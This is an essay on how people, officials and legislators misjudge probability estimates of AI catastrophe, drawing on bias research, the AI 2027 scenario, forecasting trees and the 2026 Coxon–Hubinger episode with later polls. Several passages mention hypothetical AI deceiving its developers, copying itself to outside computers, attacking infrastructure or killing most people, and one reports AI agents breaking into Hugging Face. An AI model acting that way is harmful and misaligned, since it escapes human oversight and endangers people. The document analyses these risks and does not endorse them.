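The calculation is easy to misuse. Each 80% has to be the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. An AI that has already deceived its developers and copied itself to outside computers is probably better placed to take the next step than an average AI, so judging each step separately can make the result much too low. A sceptic can also lower the result by dividing the story into more steps. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, and someone who never gives a step more than 90% will put a twenty-step story at 12% or less, whatever the story is about.

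Even a correct multiplication gives only the probability of one story. Imagine ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The probability that at least one happens is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Proving that one of the ten scenarios is impossible lowers the total probability to 8.6%. This removes only about a tenth of the risk, even if that scenario is the most famous one.

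Real paths are rarely independent, however. If all ten require an AI that nobody can control, which has a 5% chance of existing, and each path then has a 20% chance of succeeding, each still has a 1% chance overall, but the total is now only 4.5% because the paths tend to succeed together. Refuting one path barely lowers this total, whereas showing that people will always be able to control AI reduces it to zero.

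A critic therefore has to check what the stories have in common. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, describes some routes to catastrophe that depend on people losing control of AI, such as a rogue system attacking infrastructure, and another in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. An AI that always obeyed its user would block the first kind of route but not the second.

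Optimistic forecasts also depend on a series of events all turning out as predicted. If humanity faces ten independent dangers and has a 99% chance of getting through each one, its chance of getting through all ten is 90.4%. Anyone who rejects a disaster scenario because too many things have to go wrong should also count how many things have to go right in their own forecast.

### Listing the causes

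People tend to give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call this *unpacking*. They propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so "death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" can seem likelier than "death from an accident".

Experts also judge a set of possibilities to be more probable when more of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, though they covered the same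 possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

In a second test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack, from dying in hospital to surviving more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. If different experts estimate the risks from AI-made viruses, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, adding their answers could exaggerate the total in the same way.

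The opposite problem arises when a list is incomplete, because people underestimate what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and asked them to estimate how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version with three major branches missing. They should have added all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they added only half. People who weren't mechanics overlooked even more.

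The mechanics knew from their work what else goes wrong with cars. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI catastrophes, so readers of an AI scenario are probably even worse at allowing for the branches it leaves out. They can also commit the conjunction fallacy at the same time, and so overestimate the probability of the path in the story and underestimate that of all the others.

Giving a probability for each cause can reverse the effect of listing them. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then marked how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

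| What people read besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause them | 61 |
| The same seven, with a small percentage for each | 48 |

The small percentages seem to have lowered people's impression of the total, even though the total was shown. In another experiment, people thought a drug was less likely to cause headaches when a second cause raised the risk from 70% to 70.001%.

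An adviser who breaks a 5% estimate into causes could therefore make it seem larger or smaller, depending on whether they give each cause its own probability. Karmarkar and Kupor's main experiments used totals of 58% or more, so the effect might differ at 5%. Repeating the total after the list would still be sensible.

### Imagining an outcome

Picturing an outcome while reading a scenario can also, by itself, make the outcome seem more likely. Before the 1976 US election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. The students knew the exercise was hypothetical, according to Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic*.

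Carroll attributes the effect to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Students who also explained why their candidate had won were no more affected than those who only imagined the win, so the effect doesn't seem to require a persuasive argument. It was inconsistent in a second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining the season changed their predictions about whether the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but not their predictions of the team's results.

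How easily people can imagine an event also seems to matter when the event is very unlikely. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match.

People who struggle to think of examples supporting a claim can become less convinced of it. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 1991 experiment in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding that many was hard. A legislator asked to think of a dozen ways AI could kill everyone might run out after three and conclude that the danger is small. Giving the same legislator a list of twelve would raise the estimate through unpacking, though neither exercise provides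 evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### "AI 2027"

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company as AI takes over more and more of its research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

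AI 2027 aims to be as accurate as possible, and compares the exercise to the US military playing out a war over Taiwan. It says that writing a complete story revealed questions and connections its writers would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. It also says that the scenario was close to what its writers thought the most likely course of events, but that their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later than the scenario's.

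The most likely course of events can still be improbable. Seven is the most likely total when someone rolls two dice, but it comes up on only one roll in six. A scenario with dozens of dated events has far more alternatives than a roll of two dice, so its writers can, without contradiction, call it their best guess and expect much of it to be wrong.

Many readers nevertheless took the year in the title as a firm prediction. After Kokotajlo moved his estimates to later dates, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. The race with China is central to the scenario,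 but it was already a common concern in Washington, so the interview doesn't show how much the scenario influenced him.

The psychologist Gary Marcus criticised *AI 2027* for relying on a series of long shots. This is a good reason to doubt that events will follow the story, but the calculation with ten paths shows why it is only weak evidence about the overall risk. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. His objection could be more serious, because many other scenarios also fail if there is no good reason to expect AI to automate its own development quickly.

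#### What scenarios are good for

Despite their findings, Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on a probability. Someone who writes a story about an AI takeover, rather than only saying "AI could take over", has to work out the difficult parts, such as how the AI gets money, why nobody notices and who could have stopped it. Critics can then attack each answer.

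Planners can also use a scenario for rehearsal, as governments do with the reasonable worst cases in their risk registers. Officials who act out an AI's escape from a company's computers may discover that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre. They would need to know this in many other emergencies, so the rehearsal is useful even if the scenario is very unlikely.

Using the same document to judge probability is dangerous. A writer improves a story by filling gaps with plausible causes and motives, and each addition makes the story more convincing but less probable. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, suggests counting the details that one's favourite futurist adds. Planners may also prepare too narrowly for the events they rehearsed. Writing several scenarios that start from different assumptions helps with both problems, provided nobody treats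 the set as complete.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree puts probabilities on a scenario's branches. Each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and forecasters estimate the probability of the final outcome in each case. For *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, on what would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and superforecasters estimated probabilities for the most informative ones.

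One simplified tree uses two warning events. In the first, a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that someone could soon make, at fairly low cost, a pathogen capable of causing extinction. In the second, AI systems have by 2050 caused more than a million deaths that no human intended, and experts judge that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again.

Seven superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.94% on average. They gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, and in that case their estimate would rise to 6.21%. The contribution of this branch to the total is:

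2.82% × 6.21% ≈ 0.18%

The most alarming branch therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the risk these forecasters see, so a reader who knew only that branch would miss most of the risk. Even if neither event happened, the forecasters' estimate would only halve.

The method makes the conjunction fallacy harder to commit. Each forecaster's probabilities for the branches had to add up to 100%, and the researchers showed them the overall risk their answers implied. The method also identifies which events are worth watching. McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by their *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster can expect the answer to change their estimate. A frightening event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the one with the highest value for both the superforecasters and a group of worried experts was whether AI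 systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. But one person's strong opinion had a large effect on that result.

With only seven forecasters, the numbers are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating the risk. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since an earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios may have led to the increases. If thinking through the scenarios changed their minds, the two forecasters may have noticed real dangers or merely found extinction easier to imagine, as Carroll's students did with a Carter victory.

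## Whether officials and legislators judge risk differently from the public

Most research on how people understand risk uses students or the general public, who are easier to recruit, but researchers have also tested several thousand politicians, civil servants and military officers. They mostly found the same kinds of error as in everyone else, though none of the tests involved AI. People in power might have been expected to do better, since they make uncertain decisions for a living and have staff to help them, or worse, if politics attracts unusually confident people.

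### Politicians

Tversky and Kahneman published a problem in 1981 in which health authorities choose between two responses to a disease. In a later version, the disease will infect 12,000 people. One treatment saves 4,000 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read about deaths instead. With the first treatment, 8,000 people die, and with the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 do. The choice is meant to be the same, but people gamble far more often when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

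In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a version of this problem to members of parliament (MPs) and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave the 12,000-person version to staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DFID). The figures for MPs and citizens come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

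| Who chose | Gambled when told of lives saved | Gambled when told of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the 1981 study | 28% | 78% |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% |
| 154 MPs | 41% | 80% |
| About 2,600 World Bank and DFID staff | 22% | 65% |

Changing the wording shifted MPs' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. MPs also gambled somewhat more than citizens under both wordings, but the sample included only 154 MPs, so this difference could be chance.

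Arguments about an AI race may affect politicians similarly. "If we slow down, China wins" presents caution as a certain loss, which could make racing ahead look more attractive to them than if they had heard what caution might preserve. This extrapolates from choices about an imaginary disease, and politicians may also have good reasons to worry about China.

Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether past losses make people more willing to keep funding a failing programme. In their scenario, a government had put $500 million into a loan programme that returned either $50 million or $200 million less than planned, and officials wanted another $100 million to continue it. Of 382 MPs, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among MPs to stick with a failing commitment. But the officials in the scenario predicted that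 the extra money would recover the whole shortfall, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to vote yes. If past losses were driving the votes, support should also have been higher after the larger loss, but among MPs it was slightly lower (81%, against 86% after the smaller loss). Perhaps MPs trusted the officials' forecast more than citizens did.

Other studies suggest that politicians are a little more consistent than the public. *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?* (Linde and Vis, 2016) found that Dutch MPs departed from the standard theory of rational choice in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. An earlier experiment comparing politicians with students, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, found much the same.

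Linde and Vis also asked what politicians count as a gain or a loss when a decision affects both policy and votes. Votes seemed to matter more than policy. A legislator who would lose votes by supporting an AI law may therefore see the law as a loss, even if it would make a catastrophe less likely.

*In a league of their own* compares Dutch local politicians with students and finds little difference between them. On one question, 72% of the politicians who answered committed the conjunction fallacy, judging that a woman was more likely to be both a bank employee and a feminist than to be one of the two. In a test closer to an AI scenario, both politicians and students avoided the error, giving their town a lower chance of making national headlines because of a terrorist attack than of making headlines for any reason.

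The Dutch politicians were also insensitive to the size of a problem. Those who read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their town set aside about as much money as those who read that 53 people were. When the researchers asked them directly, they said the number should affect the budget. Each politician had seen only one of the two figures, so they had nothing to compare it with.

In a broader comparison, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 effects from experiments run on both the public and political elites, and found a clear difference between the groups in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the general pattern but found that most of the experiments hadn't clearly changed anyone's answers. Of the 139 effects they considered suitable, 28 were clear among the public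 and 30 among the elites. This makes it less certain that the two groups respond alike than Kertzer's result suggests, because they will also look alike when an experiment affects neither.

In 63% of the cases where elites responded, the size of their response clearly differed from the public's. That share is probably too high, because selecting cases with a strong elite response also selects some where the response was strong by chance. The evidence that politicians make the same kinds of error as the public is better than the evidence that their errors are the same size.

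### Civil servants

The framing experiment was part of a larger survey of 2,878 World Bank and DFID staff. Banuri and colleagues also showed staff a small table of results and asked which of two conclusions it supported. They chose the numbers so that comparing only the most obvious ones would give the wrong answer. While 65% of staff read the table correctly when it was about a cream for skin rashes, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing, when the same numbers were about whether a higher minimum wage helped the poor.

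Political views explained some of the errors. Staff with the strongest views on income inequality were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely than neutral staff to read the minimum wage table correctly when it contradicted their views. Their views made no difference to how they read the skin cream table. Their employers require them to be impartial, so an official who dislikes regulation, or one who wants more of it, could easily misread evidence about AI risk.

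In a follow-up with 81 DFID staff, people answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, though some of that may have come from seeing the question a second time. Discussion didn't reduce the framing effect. Banuri and colleagues suggest that talking helps when a problem has a right answer that one person can show the other, whereas choosing between a gamble and a sure thing is a matter of preference. A committee might therefore catch a member who mistakes a conditional estimate for an overall one, but still be swayed by the wording of the options.

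#### Good news and wide ranges

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers changed their minds. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of effects an imaginary programme might have on school enrolment. They then saw study results better or worse than they had expected, shown with a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none, and assigned probabilities again.

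People changed their estimates more after good news than after equally bad news, and they paid too little attention to the margin of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' theorem would justify. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect would also be 31% too narrow.

Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers did, despite knowing less about such programmes. The study found no clear difference between their biases and those of the other groups, but only about 84 of the 400 participants were policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

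If officials neglect ranges in the same way when they read about AI, telling them that "most answers fell between 0% and 70%" may do little to lower their confidence in a median of 5%. Good news is harder to define for AI risk than for someone who runs a school programme, for whom it is evidence that the programme works. A minister might welcome a low estimate of AI risk, but a campaigner for regulation might welcome a high one.

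Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of a study's precision when they saw the number of participants instead of the margin of error. With AI estimates, the number of participants could mislead. Testing a school programme on more children makes the measured effect more reliable, but asking more researchers about extinction only gives a more reliable measure of what researchers believe. An official told that 2,778 researchers took part could easily think the estimate itself was precise.

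#### Insensitivity to impact

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US government employees and members of the public to value programmes that did different amounts of good. The government sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

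Toma and Bell found that officials were more sensitive than the public to a programme's impact, but even officials' valuations rose far less than proportionally. They measured sensitivity as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the value people place on a programme when its impact rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the impact would double the valuation. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised their valuation by about 26%. The public's elasticity was 0.21, which corresponds to a rise of about 16%.

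Two displays made the employees' valuations more sensitive to impact. One showed programmes side by side, and the other converted several features of a programme's impact into a single measure. They raised the elasticity by about 0.20, enough for a doubling of impact to raise the valuation by about 44%. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a summary of the research, reports that people with more self-reported experience of evaluations were no more sensitive than others. That suggests the difficulty is in interpreting a figure shown on its own, which training in evaluation doesn't remove.

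A legislator who sees only one proposal for reducing AI risk may have the same difficulty. A law that cuts the risk by two percentage points and one that cuts it by 0.2 points could both be described as "reducing the risk of extinction", and could attract similar support unless legislators see them side by side. However, the programmes in Toma and Bell's study had measurable effects, while any estimate of an AI law's effect would be a guess.

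Officials can make these errors and still value evidence. A research brief from Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which 900 officials from 657 Brazilian municipalities were willing to pay about $36 on average to learn the results of an evaluation of an early childhood programme.

### Security officials

National security officials are the closest match to people weighing an AI catastrophe, because they often deal with probabilities of rare and serious events. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were attending military colleges, and about three-quarters of them were serving officers and the rest civilians.

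The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. They did about as badly as people recruited online to take the same survey. Two minutes of training clearly reduced their overconfidence.

The officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they believed something was true or would happen when it wasn't or didn't. Friedman suggests that this could help explain why governments exaggerate threats and expect too much change. An official with this habit might overestimate either the chance of an AI catastrophe or the chance that a safety plan will work, perhaps depending on which statement they are asked to judge.

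Surveys like this measure quick, intuitive judgements. Agencies' considered forecasts can have the opposite fault. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Those analysts were writing for senior readers as part of their job, and may have been wary of making bold predictions. A minister's first reaction to a briefing is probably more like a survey answer, whereas a formal assessment of AI risk may be more like the Canadian forecasts.

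#### What exact numbers do

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers because they fear that readers will take "70%" to be more scientific than it is. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. If this fear is justified, giving officials a probability of AI catastrophe could lead them to act too boldly or to stop looking for information.

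In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested how 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online judged proposals for risky action when the probabilities were given in either words or numbers. People who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering information first, the reverse of what the agencies feared.

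When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, they were more overconfident using numbers than using words, especially if they were less accurate to begin with. An official may therefore be better off reading a careful forecaster's number than coming up with their own.

It's hard to say which AI policy the added caution would favour. In the experiment, the risky action was the one proposed to participants. For AI, both rapid development and a strict new law are risky, so caution could count against whichever one the official is asked to approve. The interest in more information is easier to apply to AI, and would be useful because people expect to learn a lot about the speed of progress by 2030.

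### How the job differs

Experiments can include ministers, but they can't easily reproduce the risk of losing office for being wrong, because a wrong survey answer has no consequences for the person who gives it.

#### Blame

Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a costly AI law earns a minister 1 unit of blame, and failing to pass it before a disaster earns 10. The minister gets the 1 unit whether the law prevented a disaster or none was coming, because in both cases voters see an expensive law and no disaster. A minister who cared only about blame would pass the law if the probability of disaster was above 10%.

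Suppose the disaster, if it comes, has only a one-in-five chance of arriving while the minister is in office. The expected blame for missing it then falls from 10 units to 2, and the threshold rises to 50%. Human extinction would leave nobody to blame the minister, so no probability would be high enough.

Most ministers care about more than blame, and fear of blame can also make them act. In the swine flu affair of 1976, David Mathews thought no government could defend having done nothing, but the feared pandemic would have arrived within months. An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 creates no such pressure. The risk of smaller AI disasters might, since they could happen soon and most voters would survive to blame ministers.

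Evidence on how accountability affects politicians' judgement is weak. Sheffer and colleagues told some MPs that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote on the loan programme. This made no clear difference: 81% of them supported the programme, compared with 86% of the other MPs. Accountability may still have an effect, because an imaginary election in a survey is a poor substitute for a real one.

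Fear of blame can also stop organisations from learning how good their judgement is. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their own accuracy, arguing that the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

#### Staff and time

Senior politicians rarely read research themselves. Vivalt and Coville studied middle-ranking officials partly because the people above them often rely on their briefings. An estimate of AI catastrophe may pass from a panel's report to a think tank, then to an aide and then to a minister, and anyone along the way can drop the date or condition attached to it.

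Staff can introduce errors as well as correct them. Banuri and colleagues observe that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and burying questionable assumptions in footnotes. Staff may also want a different kind of briefing than the legislators they work for. In the breast cancer trial, legislators preferred data, while their staff preferred a story.

Because officials have little time, experiments may also overestimate how carefully they think about a probability, even when the participants are officials. Vivalt and Coville's typical participant spent 32 minutes on the survey, about as long as the meetings described in the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The essay's writer, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI, expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff who has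 twenty other priorities.

### What is known about officials and AI estimates

Direct evidence is limited. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of US national security professionals measured their own beliefs about the risk from AI, not how they would interpret someone else's estimate. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing how legislators interpret a probability estimate of AI catastrophe.

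The think tank head's essay is the most detailed account from someone who briefs officials, and it suggests that many have never heard the estimates. At least a third of the policymakers the writer has met in international forums didn't know that serious people consider AI a catastrophic risk. The writer counted 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7% of the total, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. This count doesn't measure how many members understand the probability of the risk, because some may discuss it without understanding the probability and others may understand but say nothing.

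The essay argues for more spending on the kind of work its writer does, as the writer acknowledges, and the officials a think tank meets are not a random sample. But some of its evidence doesn't depend on the writer's impressions. According to figures it cites from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The writer's team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one.

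Groups that worry about catastrophe sometimes deliberately leave it out of their submissions to officials. One essay describes a joint submission by around ten organisations that named no specific risk because they feared that an official who disagreed about one would dismiss the rest. An official who reads only documents like that never sees a probability estimate, so cannot misunderstand one.

The essay also mentions that some policymakers were left "shaken" by hearing Roman Yampolskiy argue at an event that catastrophe is 99.999% certain. They may have been reacting to the horror of the outcome, as people did to the electric shock in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, or they may have learned something new. To find out which, someone would have to give similar audiences the same talk with different probabilities.

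Advisers still have to infer much of what they would most like to know about officials from studies of other people. Most of the evidence on how readers interpret probability words, respond to very small risks and combine forecasts comes from students and the public. The results on framing and insensitivity to size make it reasonable to expect similar errors from legislators, but not to assume the errors would be equally large.

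*What policymakers want* (2026) uses a design that could fill part of this gap. Policymakers see tables of evidence about two programmes that differ in features such as cost, sample size and evaluation method, and say which programme, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use. A researcher could instead vary the median estimate of AI catastrophe, the spread of opinion and the expected effect of a law, and test which of these affects legislators' choices. Asking participants afterwards what the estimate meant would also help, because someone can choose sensibly while believing that 5% is the share of experts who expect a disaster.

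## How audiences have responded to estimates of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 one researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction became international news, and senators and the US president responded to the warning within days. Pollsters then asked Americans how worried they were. This is the best-documented public response to an estimate of AI catastrophe, but nobody controlled what people saw or heard, so it's hard to tell how much the number itself mattered. Researchers controlled what people read more closely in a few experiments and message tests, but most were small or had other serious weaknesses.

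### One resignation and one number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years helping to train AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His own estimate was a chance of more than 10% within the next decade.

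This was one person's figure, not an aggregate estimate, and Coxon gave no probability. Hubinger's reply switched from "we" to "I" within two sentences, and a hurried reader could easily attribute the number to the "we", as the Los Angeles Times did.

The dates are also easy to mix up. "The end of the decade" means about 2030, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The Irish Times headline about a "10% chance" of AI killing us all by 2030 seems to have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, which makes the forecast more alarming.

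Aggregate estimates from the same year were much lower. In May and June, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure was at least five times as high, even though it was for a worse outcome and a shorter period. He may know things that the panel doesn't, or he may be unusually worried. A reader who saw only his post couldn't tell how typical his estimate was.

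Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Coxon told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" right now, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

### How people heard it

Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside took Hubinger's estimate as a warning about safety, but Hubinger's colleagues weren't surprised by it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

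The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger's estimate as something close to a confession. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses the company's staff of working on something they regard as a weapon of mass destruction and "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". His "likely" replaces Hubinger's "more than 10%". Newport doesn't believe that the AI agents in question can become superintelligent on their own, so the estimate didn't persuade him that extinction was near. He was angry that people who believed it carried on working, and an estimate of 2% would probably have made him almost as angry.

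Other people suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That answers the suspicion about Coxon, but not about Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. In a Politico poll the following week, about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings about extinction, and 26% thought the warnings were a marketing strategy, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish news report.

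### What politicians said

According to The Indian Express, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. The newspaper also reported that President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, but worried about what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI" against China. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former Treasury minister in Britain proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Cumhuriyet reports that Trump later alleged a sick conspiracy was behind talk of AI getting out of control.

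None of these remarks includes a probability. The politicians either took the danger seriously or dismissed it, and nobody argued that the chance was 1% instead of 10%, or asked what Hubinger's figure was based on. Trump answered one risk by pointing to another. Nothing in the remarks suggests that the size of the number affected anyone's position, though short statements to reporters are a poor guide to how someone reasons in private.

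Sam Altman also responded, telling OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, and a spokesperson for Anthropic said the company wanted to work with the rest of the industry on the pace of new releases. Both companies had reasons to say this that were unrelated to Hubinger's estimate, since they were preparing to sell shares and facing new laws.

### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

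It is unclear how much of the public reaction was due to the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. Coxon's post spread furthest, with over 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026), and it contained no percentage. Axios wrote that the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it. That may be true, but besides giving the 10% estimate, Hubinger confirmed the warning as a senior insider and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Either of those could have alarmed people without the number.

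Similar estimates had also been public for some time. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". All three are much better known than Hubinger. Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which had about a million.

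Much had changed by September 2026 for the people hearing Coxon's warning. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI's head of research had published his own post earlier in the same week as Coxon's. Congressional elections were two months away. Opposition to data centres had grown, and over 70% of Americans didn't want one near them, so the warning reached many people who already disliked what AI companies were building.

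Lichtenberg also suggests an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeated, then repeat it themselves, which makes it seem more plausible still. A cascade can start by accident, for example when an early post reaches a few influential accounts. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence for or against a 10% risk.

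The timing of new laws can also be misleading. The posts may have sped up AI legislation, but work on it had already begun. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after the posts, but drafting and passing a law takes longer than a day. In July, a bipartisan House group had proposed its own audit bill, and Senate majority leader John Thune was already promising a bill on "catastrophic risks."

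### Four polls in three weeks

Several pollsters questioned Americans soon after the posts. The table draws on five sources. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* together give every answer to Politico's question. The other three are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

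| Poll | Dates (September 2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that AI will one day destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none, 15% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
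| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending on 20 | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published on 30 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

None of these questions asked for a number. The Politico question came closest because its answers described the size of the risk, but most of them used words that people interpret differently. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably call it "significant" or "moderate", and someone who puts it at 5% would have to choose between "moderate" and "very small". The 63% who chose one of the top three answers could therefore include many people who agree with the AI researchers' median of 10%, as well as people who expect humanity to be destroyed.

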